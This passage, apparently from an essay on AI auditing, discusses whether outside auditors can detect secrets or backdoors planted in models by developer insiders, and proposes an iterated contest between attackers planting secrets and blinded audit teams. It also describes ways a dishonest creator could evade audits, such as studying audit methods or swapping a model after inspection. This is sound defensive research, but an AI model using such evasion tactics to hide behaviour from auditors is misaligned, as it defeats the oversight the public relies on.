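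All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can already use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer's internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, an auditor who relies on Kimi K3.1 Pro is about six months behind the developer.

Outsiders can shorten their lag behind developers by paying for the best closed model, but then they depend on the company that sells it. When they audit a developer, they should therefore use a rival's model, because the developer's own model might act in the interest of someone at the company.

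If outsiders take a few months longer to understand a system, that matters less when the system stays in use for years. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody can re-examine them with newer tools, so a dishonest creator has to worry about methods that don't exist yet. Closed models can be re-examined only if the developer keeps the old weights and lets inspectors return to them. Later inspection also doesn't help against a plotter who needs the secret to last only a few weeks.

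Developers who release a model's weights still keep much of their advantage, because they seldom release the training data too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about data that a standard definition of open source requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together. Researchers can use such a model to practise audits in which outsiders have everything the creators had.

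### A contest between insiders and outsiders

None of these audits compared outsiders with a leading developer's own staff, so they cannot show whether insiders understand such models much better. A larger contest could settle this. A few people at a developer would plant secrets in some copies of a model and leave other copies alone. Several teams would then examine the copies without knowing which ones had secrets. One team would have the access a customer has, another would have the weights, and a third would have the weights and all the training data. The last team would be the developer's own staff, who would not know the secrets either but could use all the company's tools and records. Some of the assessors now working at OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to form one of the outside teams.

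The contest would need many more models than researchers have used with human auditors. Suppose insiders can find 80 percent of the secrets and outsiders 50 percent. If each team examined five models with secrets, the outsiders would match or beat the insiders by luck about 24 percent of the time. With 40 models each, that would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The copies without secrets would show how often each team made false accusations.

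If the developer's staff did no better than the team with a customer's access, this would support the view that nobody understands these models well enough to have an advantage, except whoever planted the secret. The public would still be at risk, because that person could exploit the model and even her colleagues could not find out. If the staff did much better than the team with a customer's access, but outsiders with the weights and data came close to the staff, the gap would be mostly due to access, and laws that gave inspectors such access would remove most of it. The most awkward result would be that outsiders failed even with the same access as the staff, because inspectors might then have to recruit people from the companies they inspect, which would make them somewhat less independent.

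A single round of attackers against auditors would soon go out of date, since a dishonest creator can study the usual audits and prepare for them. Forethought therefore proposes that the two sides take turns. The auditors keep their methods fixed while the attackers look for a secret that gets past them. If necessary, the attackers get extra powers, such as access to the model halfway through training. When an attack succeeds, the attackers keep it fixed while the auditors try to improve. If the auditors cannot win, they get a little more access or information, and the researchers record what they needed to win.

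Those records could help developers decide which precautions are worth taking. For example, if auditors win reliably only when the developer has kept a complete, tamper-proof record of its training data, companies would have to start building systems to keep such records well before the danger arrives, because they cannot reconstruct them afterwards. If attackers do much better when they know exactly how the auditors work, companies should hide parts of the audit from their own staff.

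Even a perfect audit applies only to the model the auditors examined. Davidson suspected in January that the leading companies could not reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with another. An insider who could do that could wait until the audit was over and then swap the model, without needing to hide anything in the training data.
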